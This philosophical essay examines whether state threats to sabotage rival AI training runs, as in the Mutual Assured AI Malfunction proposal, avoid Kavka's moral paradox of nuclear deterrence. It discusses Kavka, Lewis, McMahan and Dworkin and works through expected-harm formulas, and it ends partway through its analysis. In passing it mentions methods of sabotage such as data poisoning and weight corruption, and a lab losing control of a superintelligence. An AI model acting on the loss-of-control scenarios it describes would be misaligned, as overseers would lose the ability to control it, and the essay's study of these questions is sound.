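# Whether threats against AI facilities escape the moral paradox of deterrence

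## Deterrent threats and the AI facilities they are aimed at

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making others expect a harmful response to it. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers threatened to burn a rival's cities in response to an attack. Carrying out that threat would have killed millions of people who had no part in the attack, and it would have come too late to protect anyone from it. Some strategists now propose threatening to disable a rival's training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, before it yields a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Disabling the run might prevent a disaster and might kill nobody.

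That contrast bears on an old puzzle in moral philosophy. A government that sincerely threatens to destroy cities intends to do something terribly wrong if deterrence fails, yet its threat may keep the peace. Gregory Kavka developed this puzzle into paradoxes about morality, and David Gauthier developed it into paradoxes about rationality. If sabotaging an AI project could itself be right, then a government that threatens to do so may not intend anything wrong, and the moral paradox may not arise.

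People close to government have begun to discuss such attacks openly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a proposal by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes wants US agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers, against a Chinese bid for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks). The proposal does not call for a strike. Data centers have also become targets in ordinary wars. Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, and Ukrainian drones knocked out three of Yandex's that October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'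 *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### Threats, intentions and early force

A sincere threat expresses a conditional intention, an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. Someone who means to take the train tomorrow if it rains has that intention today, whether or not it rains. Deterrent intentions are unusual because they are meant to prevent their own condition from coming about. The traveler is not trying to influence the rain, but a government resolves to retaliate so that neither the attack nor the retaliation will happen. A government can also bluff by threatening retaliation it does not intend, and a bluff that nobody sees through deters as well as a sincere threat.

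Deterrence needs more than a threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what deterrence requires in the case of AI. There must be a red line, the act or capability that a state announces will trigger its response. Rivals must know where that line is and be able to monitor it. The threatening state must have the ability and the will to carry out the threat, the threatened harm must be large enough, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits as expected. The moral difficulty comes from the will to carry out the threat, because a state that has it also has the conditional intention to do so.

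Threats differ in what carrying them out would achieve. A punishment threat promises harm after a wrong is done, without undoing or stopping it. The nuclear threat against cities is the standard example. An interdiction threat promises to stop the unwanted project before it succeeds. If deterrence fails and the rival goes ahead, a state that relied on interdiction can still prevent the outcome it feared, while one that relied on punishment can only inflict harm after losing what it wanted to protect.

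*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why punishment may be useless against a superintelligence project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, and it sets that race beside a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that waits survives. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than a threshold:

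$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage of a nuclear war, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. For illustration, take D as 100 and I as 1. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 to justify the strike. With one chance in ten it must be worth 910, and as π approaches zero the threshold grows without limit. Weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back therefore keep the peace by making π small.

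The model's AGI race has no such safeguard. If the leader controls its AGI, it dominates the follower in every domain, and the follower has nothing left to retaliate with. If the AGI escapes control, the follower is ruined as well. On those assumptions, a threat has to take effect while the project can still be stopped. This argument depends mostly on the assumption of total domination, which other writers dispute.

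The ethics of war separates two kinds of early action. Pre-emptive force is used against an imminent attack, as when a state destroys enemy bombers while they line up to take off on a raid. Preventive force is used against a danger that a state expects later, as when it bombs a half-built reactor because of the weapons the reactor might help to make in some years. Pre-emption is easier to defend, since a state facing the bombers cannot wait to see whether diplomacy or a change of heart will remove the danger.

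### The MAIM proposal

The best-known plan for deterring a bid for superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes the plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

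The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is part forecast and part advice. They expect that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority, and that capable states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advised it. They advise making those threats less dangerous through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and inspection. They deny advocating attacks, but this settles little about the ethics, because a state that followed their advice would still be threatening sabotage and, if the threat was sincere, would intend to carry it out.

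Two dangers motivate the plan. The first is that a rival keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of MAIM, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent and field weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Assurances would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. The second danger is that the rival loses control of its superintelligence. The harm would then reach the rival's allies too, so even friendly governments would have reason to object.

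Both dangers are greatest in an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous research by AI systems that build their successors. Research at machine speed could turn one state's lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. It would also leave humans with little oversight of what the systems were designing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take both dangers seriously, but also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the technical possibility of a decisive advantage as deeply uncertain but says foreign governments might be extremely worried about it anyway. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick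 to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

The two dangers, domination by the leading state and that state's loss of control over its AI, are also in tension. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a fast recursion raises the risk that the leading state loses control of its systems, and a state that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate others. Someone who wants to justify sabotage therefore cannot count both dangers in full, although a threatened state might reasonably fear either.

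Hendrycks and colleagues list responses that escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, which they treat as a last resort. States have taken similar actions before. Barnett and Scher cite Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapon program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The listed responses differ greatly in moral seriousness. Spying on a laboratory injures no one and ruining a training run wastes time and money, but a missile may kill whoever is in the building. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centers in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer bystanders. A threat against cities allows no such precaution, because it relies on the prospect of harm to their inhabitants.

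Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that physical attack would stay a last resort. If AI companies made their systems very hard to hack, perhaps with the help of AI, missiles might be the only credible threat left. A state might then risk nuclear escalation by firing on a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there. They add that an unrestrained race also risks escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They also expect any halt to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary for further progress. So the benefit to weigh against the harm of a strike is probably some years of delay, which might be very valuable if governments and researchers used the time well.

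Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at the intelligence recursion. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. They were answering critics who had complained that MAIM has no clear red lines. One critic, David Abecassis, had argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspection could support earlier red lines if that proved too short. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and apparently no rival has been willing to test the threshold.

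An inexact line is harder to defend when the response is sabotage of work that is already partly under way. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish recursion from research in which AI only assists people. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably visible, given how much AI engineering depended on coding agents. A foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it, possibly without access to the building.

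### The claim that sabotage can be justified

Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organization, and colleagues called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the unilateral and coercive party, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They write that such a threat can be "a proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power. A response is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it averts.

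Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM would not work as nuclear deterrence has, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." They argue that states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, and that the prospect of losing the project would deter a rival even if it could never identify the saboteur. They call this preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. In this report's terms, they are describing an interdiction threat.

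If they are right about both points, the threat differs from the nuclear one in exactly the respects that made the nuclear one morally troubling. But the argument needs more consistent wording than they use. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage", and its conclusion uses "retaliatory response". The later essay favors "preemption" and lists preventive war among the things that MAIM should make less likely. A retaliatory response suggests punishment. Preventive sabotage answers a danger that may be years away, even if the sabotage is called preemptive, and the comparison with Iran's nuclear program seems to fit that kind of danger better than an imminent attack.

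Rehman and colleagues also made the practical objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined rival might go ahead, but they think the threat would still push it toward less risky research methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. If it refused all negotiation, they write, this would confirm its hostile intent to its rivals, who "could then justifiably consider sober next steps." Their essay does not specify those steps, which could go beyond stopping the project.

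Hendrycks and Khoja also say little in the essay about why the sabotage would be justified. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as security experts understand the stakes. Governments have accepted many things that were wrong, so a prediction about what they will come to accept does not justify the sabotage.

The first question in testing the claim is whether a threat of sabotage has the features that made the nuclear threat paradoxical, both morally and rationally. The second is whether the sabotage itself could be justified as preventive force. Even if it could, the threat would need its own defense, because a threat can frighten a rival into rushing or lead to war, and a government might be wrong to threaten an act that it would be right to carry out.

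## Kavka's paradox: how it could be right to intend a wrong act

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) begins with nation N, a superpower that faces a nuclear-armed rival. N believes that only a threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop the rival from attacking it or blackmailing its way to world domination. It expects a sincere threat to work, and it fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that if a surprise attack destroyed it, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and keep them from ruling the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might wipe out the human race. N therefore has a strong reason to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

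### The Special Deterrent Situation

Kavka calls a case like N's a Special Deterrent Situation. A person or a state is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes the following:

1. It probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do roughly as much as the offense, or less.
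4. If the offense occurred, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the response.

Because the beliefs must be correct, a government that merely imagines it has no alternative to a sincere threat does not qualify.

Kavka later changed the condition about the size of the harms. In his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, which reprints the paper as its first chapter, he still requires both harms to be very large but no longer compares them directly. Instead, the amounts and probabilities of harm must be such that a rational utilitarian evaluation, which weighs expected benefits against expected harms for everyone, would substantially favor having the intention.

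A rough calculation shows the difference. Let H be the harm of the offense and S the harm of the response. Let p be the chance of the offense if the defender lacks the intention, and q the chance if the defender has it and would act on it. Without the intention the expected harm is pH. With it the expected harm is q(H + S), because the response would come on top of an offense that had happened anyway. The intention lowers the expected harm when

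$$pH > q(H+S)$$

If intending to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 5 percent, it lowers the expected harm as long as retaliation would do less than nine times the harm of the attack. The 1978 wording excludes retaliation eight times as harmful as the attack, but the later wording could include it.

A full evaluation would also have to count factors like the danger of accidental war, for which nobody has good numbers. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) quotes a State Department official who had heard talk of calculated risk for years but had never seen a calculation.

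The four conditions describe a predicament but don't settle what anyone should do in it, so Kavka added a moral assumption that when a very great deal of utility is at stake, one should perform the act with the highest expected utility. He had in mind stakes on the order of life and death for a very large number of people. He restricted the assumption in three ways. The stakes must be harms to avoid, since few people would accept a serious injustice to one person for the sake of extra benefits to others. People must be likely to suffer serious injustices if the agent does something less useful. And the act with the highest expected utility must carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

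The last restriction is a concession to absolutists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. The assumption never requires an absolutist to kill the innocent, though it does require her to accept a small risk that she will later do so. Kavka acknowledges in a footnote that some absolutists could refuse, but they would have to extend their prohibitions beyond evil acts, for example to intending wrong acts or knowingly running the risk of doing them. Several of his critics later did something like this.

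### Three paradoxes

According to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thought this so obvious that philosophers rarely stated it, and he found it at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and others. A man whose murder plan fails only because the victim has a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. If he instead changes his mind, he seems to have corrected a fault. Attaching a condition to the intention makes little difference. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbor at the next insult deserves no credit if the neighbor happens to stay polite.

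In a Special Deterrent Situation, however, it seems right to form the intention to carry out the response, even though carrying it out would be wrong by definition. The intention is probably necessary to prevent a grave injustice and very likely to succeed, and utilitarian considerations favor it. Because it will probably succeed, it brings only a small risk of actually killing the innocent. The case therefore meets all the restrictions on Kavka's assumption, so the defender should form the intention. The moral paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

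The result is easier to believe given how unusual deterrent intentions are. People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it will bring. A government with a deterrent intention may have no wish to retaliate. It wants to have the intention because of how that will affect the rival's calculations. Kavka uses the term "autonomous effects" for the effects an intention has whether or not anyone acts on it. Most intentions have only slight autonomous effects, so it does little harm to judge them only by the act intended. But a deterrent intention may prevent a war, and if it works, nobody performs the intended act. The case of the man with the grudge against his neighbor is different because he is not trying to prevent the insult, and an insult is no catastrophe.

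Kavka also asked whether a good person could form such an intention. A rational and morally good leader in a Special Deterrent Situation knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. She is not morally good if she doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and she is irrational if she does but is still disposed to retaliate. Pledging to retaliate would only be an attempt to form the intention. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and all her reasons are for having the intention, with none sufficient for retaliating.

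A vengeful leader would have no such difficulty, which comes from the good leader's virtue rather than from ignorance or weakness. So in some situations a right act is possible for some people but impossible for anyone who is both rational and good. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

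She might hand control of the weapons to someone who longs for revenge, or to a machine that fires automatically. If neither is available, she can try to turn her future self into the kind of person who would retaliate. Kavka compares her to a lazy student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates. She would put herself through reeducation and come out caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. If having the intention is important enough, it would be right for her to try. This contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, which holds that it is wrong to deliberately reduce one's own moral virtue. By the same reasoning, leaders who already have the vengeful intention might be wrong to reform.

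The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that it is incoherent to speak of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity, because a person who was right to make the sacrifice would have kept her integrity. Kavka replies that a person can lose virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process that will later make her worse. That seems correct, since the leader who enters the reeducation program acts from concern for others but comes out without it.

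In 1978 Kavka saw no entirely satisfactory solution to the paradox. A strict utilitarian could accept all three results and drop the principles they contradict. Someone who thought only character and will matter morally could reject the assumption about utility. Kavka thought most people could do neither comfortably.

### Whether a bluff would do

A leader might avoid this problem by bluffing, since an undetected bluff would still deter and involves no intention to kill anyone. Kavka agrees that bluffing is generally promising, and he infers that there are few actual Special Deterrent Situations. But a bluff can fail if the defender is a bad liar, if a shrewd rival knows the defender well, or if the defender is a group that must decide collectively, which makes a secret harder to keep.

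Kavka's theoretical point would hold even if bluffing always worked in practice, because the Wrongful Intentions Principle is supposed to hold for all intentions. If a situation could arise in which the principle failed, it would be sound in practice only by luck. Kavka also answers the objection that a good leader would do better to bluff than to try to corrupt herself, which is unlikely to work. He replies that she can do both, and keep bluffing if the attempt fails. When the disaster is large enough, even a small improvement in the odds of preventing it matters a great deal.

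States have a further difficulty with bluffing. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, points out that a president might be bluffing, but an order to launch the missiles must pass through a long chain of officers. If all of them were bluffing too, the rival would soon find out. The armed forces therefore select and train people who will fire when ordered. Politicians in a democracy also couldn't campaign on a promise to bluff. Citizens who vote for deterrence authorize their leaders to have the real intention.

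A less deceptive alternative is to keep the weapons without deciding in advance whether to use them. Kavka doubts that this makes much moral difference. He suggests that a group intends to do something under a given condition if it has the ability, has plans for using it, and would be likely to follow them. On this account, a nation could intend to retaliate even if its leaders had never made up their minds, because its plans and command system made retaliation likely. This could be true even if every citizen secretly opposed retaliation but would go along because everyone else seemed to favor it. Leaving the question open might also weaken deterrence against a less cautious future rival, and so make war more likely.

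### Kenny's defense of the principle

In his later book, Kavka restated the moral paradox as three claims that cannot all be true: it would be wrong to retaliate; it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate; and if an act would be wrong under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it under those conditions. The third claim is the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Gauthier, writing about rationality, rejected the counterpart of the first claim, that retaliation would be irrational. The philosopher Anthony Kenny accepted the first and third claims and concluded that the intention was wrong too.

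In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985) thinks it hard to deny that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend it. Much of his argument therefore concerns whether any use of nuclear weapons could be both morally acceptable and frightening enough to deter. He grants that some uses might be acceptable, such as intercepting missiles, attacking submarines with depth charges, or setting off a bomb over an uninhabited area as a warning. But nobody claims that threats of this kind would be enough to deter.

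Kenny gives more weight to the case for a limited attack on an aggressor's armies, transport and command, in which civilian deaths would be an unwanted side effect. He calls this the most powerful form of the ethical case for the deterrent, but rejects it because the attack would probably kill tens of millions of people and could provoke massive retaliation. His case against deterrence therefore depends partly on facts. If some threatened act were both acceptable and sufficient to deter, the Wrongful Intentions Principle would give him no objection to intending it.

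The American Catholic bishops and Cardinal Basil Hume in Britain tried to condemn any use of nuclear weapons while tolerating deterrence for a time, as a step toward disarmament. Kenny thinks that a government could consistently keep weapons it had resolved never to use. Deterrence works by giving an adversary something to consider before attacking, and firing the missiles later cannot make a failed deterrent succeed. But the weapons might stop deterring an adversary who learned of the resolution. Kavka is more critical of the American bishops, who he thinks seem to endorse all three of the inconsistent claims.

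Kavka objects that Kenny offers little support for the Wrongful Intentions Principle beyond restating it. Kenny had argued elsewhere that people cannot really have a conditional intention if they are certain its condition will never arise, and that without such certainty the intention is wrong. Kavka replies that forming the intention can be right if it is likely enough to prevent the offense, and that Kenny gives no reason for demanding certainty.

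Other defenders of the principle argued from examples. Douglas Lackey imagined a man who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he will probably never meet one. The resolution is still plainly wrong. Kavka answers that this resolution prevents nothing. In his version, the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him. Only a sincere readiness to spit will keep the minority away, because its spies would see through a pretense. Forming the intention does seem permissible in this case. James Sterba's example was a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. In Kavka's version, you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it at once for an operation that will save his child's life.

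The new version of Lackey's case is persuasive, but the intended wrong in it is tiny compared with the massacre it prevents. In the new version of Sterba's case the intended wrong is a killing, which is closer to nuclear deterrence, but Kavka claims only that the threat is no longer clearly impermissible. His examples show that the principle is less obvious than it looked, but they do not refute someone who, like Kenny, would rather accept a greater risk of catastrophe than intend a massacre.

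### Lewis on accepting both judgments

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He sees no contradiction, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and each can be judged on its own merits.

That leaves the question of how to judge a person who forms the intention and is ready to carry it out. If American deterrence fitted Kavka's description, the officers in the missile fields would be benefactors of their country, but they would also be ready to massacre people in Moscow and Warsaw who were themselves victims of the Soviet government. Lewis says such an officer is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that only a God who has to send him to Heaven or Hell needs a single verdict on him. The same reply makes self-corruption less puzzling, because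 the leader who volunteers for it is good beforehand and evil afterward.

Lewis also insists that most deterrence is not paradoxical. The intention and the act may both be wrong, because there is an independent reason not to form the intention, such as the threat being too risky or unlikely to work, or a bluff doing as well. Or both may be right, because there is an independent reason to carry out the threat, namely that doing so would serve a genuine purpose or at least have some chance of serving one. An interdiction threat could be of this second kind, since carrying it out would stop the unwanted project.

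Lewis thought that real nuclear deterrence was not paradoxical either. After a nuclear attack, the American president would know little more than that many bombs had gone off. The president could not rule out that there was still a country to protect, or that a counterattack could stop the war or destroy missiles still in their silos. So a president need only intend to strike back if, and as far as, it would be right to do so. Lewis thought this intention provided "deterrence galore", since even the most careful attack on Soviet missiles would destroy a great deal else. It would be wrong for officers to form any worse intention, because it would add danger without being needed.

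Lewis's argument has two weak points. First, a president who cannot be sure that a counterattack is useless may have only a slim hope that it will do any good, and that may not be enough to permit killing millions of people. Lewis says only that the counterattack "might well be right". Second, he is confident that a scrupulous intention deters well enough, but Kavka notes that a rival could move its most valuable military and economic assets into cities, leaving a scrupulous defender with nothing it was willing to hit. Kavka also worries about reckless leaders who might not fear a limited response, and whose recklessness other governments might be slow to recognize, as they were with Hitler. He concludes that we do not know whether nuclear deterrence is a paradoxical case.

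### McMahan and Dworkin on risk

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought that many of its opponents were relying on a bad argument. The argument, which he calls the Deontologist's Argument, is that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do, and that credible deterrence requires that intention. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, apart from their consequences.) McMahan asks whether the prohibition on the intention is absolute. If it is not, good enough consequences could outweigh it, and defenders of deterrence will say that preserving peace and freedom does. If it is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, which the argument's own supporters do not seem to believe. The American bishops, for example, were willing to tolerate deterrence for a while,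 but would never have tolerated burning cities, even temporarily.

Dworkin, who argues that both the threat and the use are wrong, replies that two acts can be impermissible without being equally bad. Firing a pistol loaded with six bullets at a baby is worse than firing one loaded with five, but both are impermissible. This answers the objection that an absolute prohibition must make all violations equally bad, but it does not explain why the bishops allowed deterrence to continue if they thought it was forbidden.

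McMahan also gives a case in which a country that has not formed an intention to retaliate can be more likely to do so than one that has. Two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia, face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately left the question undecided, though they might well fire under the pressure of an attack. Their enemy senses this hesitation. Suppose Sinceria has a 2 percent chance of being attacked and would then retaliate with 90 percent probability, while Incertia has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and would then retaliate with 40 percent probability. The overall chance of retaliation is 1.8 percent for Sinceria and 4 percent for Incertia. Yet the Deontologist's Argument counts only against Sinceria, because only its leaders intend to retaliate.

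In another case, a head of state with sole control of the weapons threatens to use them but is certain never to do so. The bluff protects millions of people with no chance of a launch, and McMahan thinks this leader would have a duty to bluff. The Deontologist's Argument seems to rule out the bluff, because the officers who believe the threat have the forbidden intention. Dworkin replies that the officers intend only to obey orders, like soldiers everywhere. This reply is weak, because an officer who knows that the order would be to destroy a city, and who means to obey it, intends to destroy the city if ordered to.

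McMahan proposes a different objection to deterrence. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks having it done in one's name. A person can risk deliberately doing wrong, as a man with a violent temper does when he buys a gun. On this view, being undecided does not excuse the leaders of Incertia, and the lone bluffer does nothing wrong. McMahan accepts that sufficiently bad consequences of giving up deterrence could override the objection. He and Kavka therefore disagree less than they appear to, since both have to consider how large the risk is and what taking it achieves.

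Dworkin thinks it matters whether a defense relies on endangering civilians, as well as how much it endangers them. He compares two imaginary defenses. One, which he takes from Kavka, deflects half of all incoming missiles onto the enemy's cities, which the defender has chosen in advance as targets. The other bounces half of the missiles back to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities. The danger to civilians might be the same, but Dworkin would permit only the bounce-back device. A defender with that device would have no reason to object if the enemy moved its missiles far from its cities. But a defender who targets cities needs civilians to be in danger for the plan to work, and would have to aim at them again if the enemy dispersed its population.

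Kavka replies that someone who accepts danger rather than shift it onto others may be a better person, but that shifting it can still be permissible. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people in the street. The example misses Dworkin's point because the threat against cities would not work if the cities were empty. Throwing out the dynamite would work just as well with nobody in the street, so it resembles the bounce-back device instead.

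Dworkin holds that it is impermissible to bomb noncombatants because it is impermissible to threaten them, so his objection also does not depend on the Wrongful Intentions Principle. In his view, we owe the people we threaten a justification for endangering them. An aggressor has no complaint, because we could use force against him in self-defense, but we have no comparable justification to offer a child who lives in the aggressor's capital.

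### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon questioned the more general idea that an agent's intentions can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Their main target was the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be wrong to cause a harm intentionally even where it would be permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon says that to his knowledge nobody has satisfactorily explained why this difference should matter. He also cites Thomson's Loop case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. The side track loops back toward the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one. Turning it still seems permissible, although the one person's death is part of the means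 of saving the five.

Holton traces this criticism to the thought that someone deciding whether an act is permissible should look outward, to the action. Scanlon holds that the killings whose wrongness double effect seems to explain are wrong because the expected benefit does not justify an exception to the prohibition on killing. He leaves open whether intentions affect permissibility in other cases.

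When applied to deterrence, this approach focuses on what a government does when it builds weapons and issues threats, and on the dangers and benefits that result. The government's resolve to retaliate would matter because it makes retaliation more likely, and perhaps because it reveals something about the leaders' characters. But the Wrongful Intentions Principle is about forming an intention, while Thomson and Scanlon were writing mainly about the intentions with which people act. A government usually forms its intention to retaliate in order to prevent war, which is an excellent aim. One could therefore agree with Scanlon about trolleys and still hold that resolving to commit a massacre is itself a wrong kind of act. But it would be harder to explain why that act is wrong if intentions otherwise bear only on character and blame.

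Philosophers still disagree about whether intentions affect the permissibility of an act. McMahan (2009) recalls that when he was an editor of *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, several younger philosophers submitted papers that dismissed double effect in a footnote. He took this as evidence of a decisive shift in opinion. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that confounding factors undermine the cases Thomson, Scanlon and Frances Kamm had used against the relevance of intentions. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Scanlon that intentions do not affect permissibility but finds the best-known arguments for this view flawed. He thinks the strongest evidence for it is that every attempt to show that intentions do affect permissibility has failed.

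Kavka's later solution requires a smaller change. He would keep the Wrongful Intentions Principle for ordinary cases but exempt what he calls problematic intentions, which would do harm if fulfilled but whose autonomous effects make them beneficial on the whole. He still grants that an intention to commit a massacre is bad in some way and that there is something wrong with a person who has it. He denies only that forming it must be wrong. One reason for the exemption, apart from solving the paradox, is that the intuitions behind the principle come from cases in which an intention matters chiefly because it leads to the act.

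Anyone who rejects the Wrongful Intentions Principle, either altogether or for deterrent intentions, faces no moral paradox. She can already accept that a government could be right to form an intention it should never carry out. Proof that the threatened act would be right would still matter to her, because it would remove McMahan's worry about risking a wrong act and would let the good leader make a sincere threat without corrupting herself. For someone who agrees with Kenny, the same proof would remove the central objection to the threat.

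## Whether a threat of sabotage meets Kavka's conditions

Suppose that a rival state has built its largest training facility in a desert, far from any town. Another state, the defender, has repeatedly warned the rival that it will disable the facility if an intelligence recursion starts there. The defender's agents have found a way into the training software and plan to corrupt the model so badly that the rival has to start again. Nobody expects the sabotage to kill anyone. Suppose also that the defender is right that if it does nothing, the recursion will probably end with the rival either dominating everyone else or losing control of its AI.

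Real threats will rarely be this clean, but the case is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Their examples include poisoning the training data, corrupting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and interfering with the software that handles faulty chips. If even a threat like this turned out to be paradoxical, threats that endanger people would be unlikely to escape the paradox.

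### The four conditions applied to the desert facility

Kavka's first condition is that the defender probably has to intend harm to innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense. A threat of sabotage does not meet this condition on any natural reading, though it could on a very literal one. Investors would lose money and engineers would lose months of work, and some of these people may be blameless. But trade sanctions routinely impose losses like these, which are far less serious than the killing Kavka had in mind.

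A threat of sabotage can raise the paradox even if it endangers no bystanders, because the paradox only requires the threatened response to be wrong for some reason. In the nuclear case, that reason is the harm to innocent people, but Kavka begins his paper by mentioning other reasons why a response might be wrong, for example that the wrongdoer is insane or that the response is out of proportion to the offense. Suppose the defender had sworn never to tamper with the rival's computers, and that breaking this oath would be wrong whatever it achieved. No bystander would be in danger, but it would still be puzzling whether the defender could rightly intend to break its oath in order to prevent a catastrophe.

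The first condition also requires that a bluff would probably fail. Sabotage may be easier to bluff about than nuclear retaliation, since it needs only a few specialists rather than a long chain of officers trained to fire. But a government that thinks the sabotage justified has little reason to bluff. It wants to stop the recursion anyway, so it doesn't have to make itself intend the sabotage just to deter its rival.

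The second condition, that the intention would very likely deter, is doubtful. Rehman and colleagues objected to MAIM that a rival loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. If that is right, the rival may continue and risk sabotage. This would be disastrous for a nuclear threat, because all of its benefit comes from deterring. A threat of sabotage can still do good by being carried out if it fails to deter. A small addition to the earlier calculation for Kavka's nation N shows how much this matters.

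H and S are again the harms of the disaster and the response, and p and q the chances that the rival goes ahead without and with the defender's intention. Let r be the chance that the response prevents the disaster after the rival has gone ahead. The intention lowers the expected harm when

$$pH > q\,[\,S + (1-r)H\,]$$

For pure retaliation, r is zero and the formula is the same as before. Suppose H is 100 and the threat cuts the chance of a recursion only from 50 percent to 45. Suppose also that the sabotage does 5 units of harm, including the risk of a wider conflict, and succeeds four times in five. The expected harm is then 50 without the intention and 0.45 × (5 + 20), or about 11, with it. A nuclear threat that reduced the chance of attack equally little, backed by retaliation as harmful as the attack, would raise the expected harm to 90.

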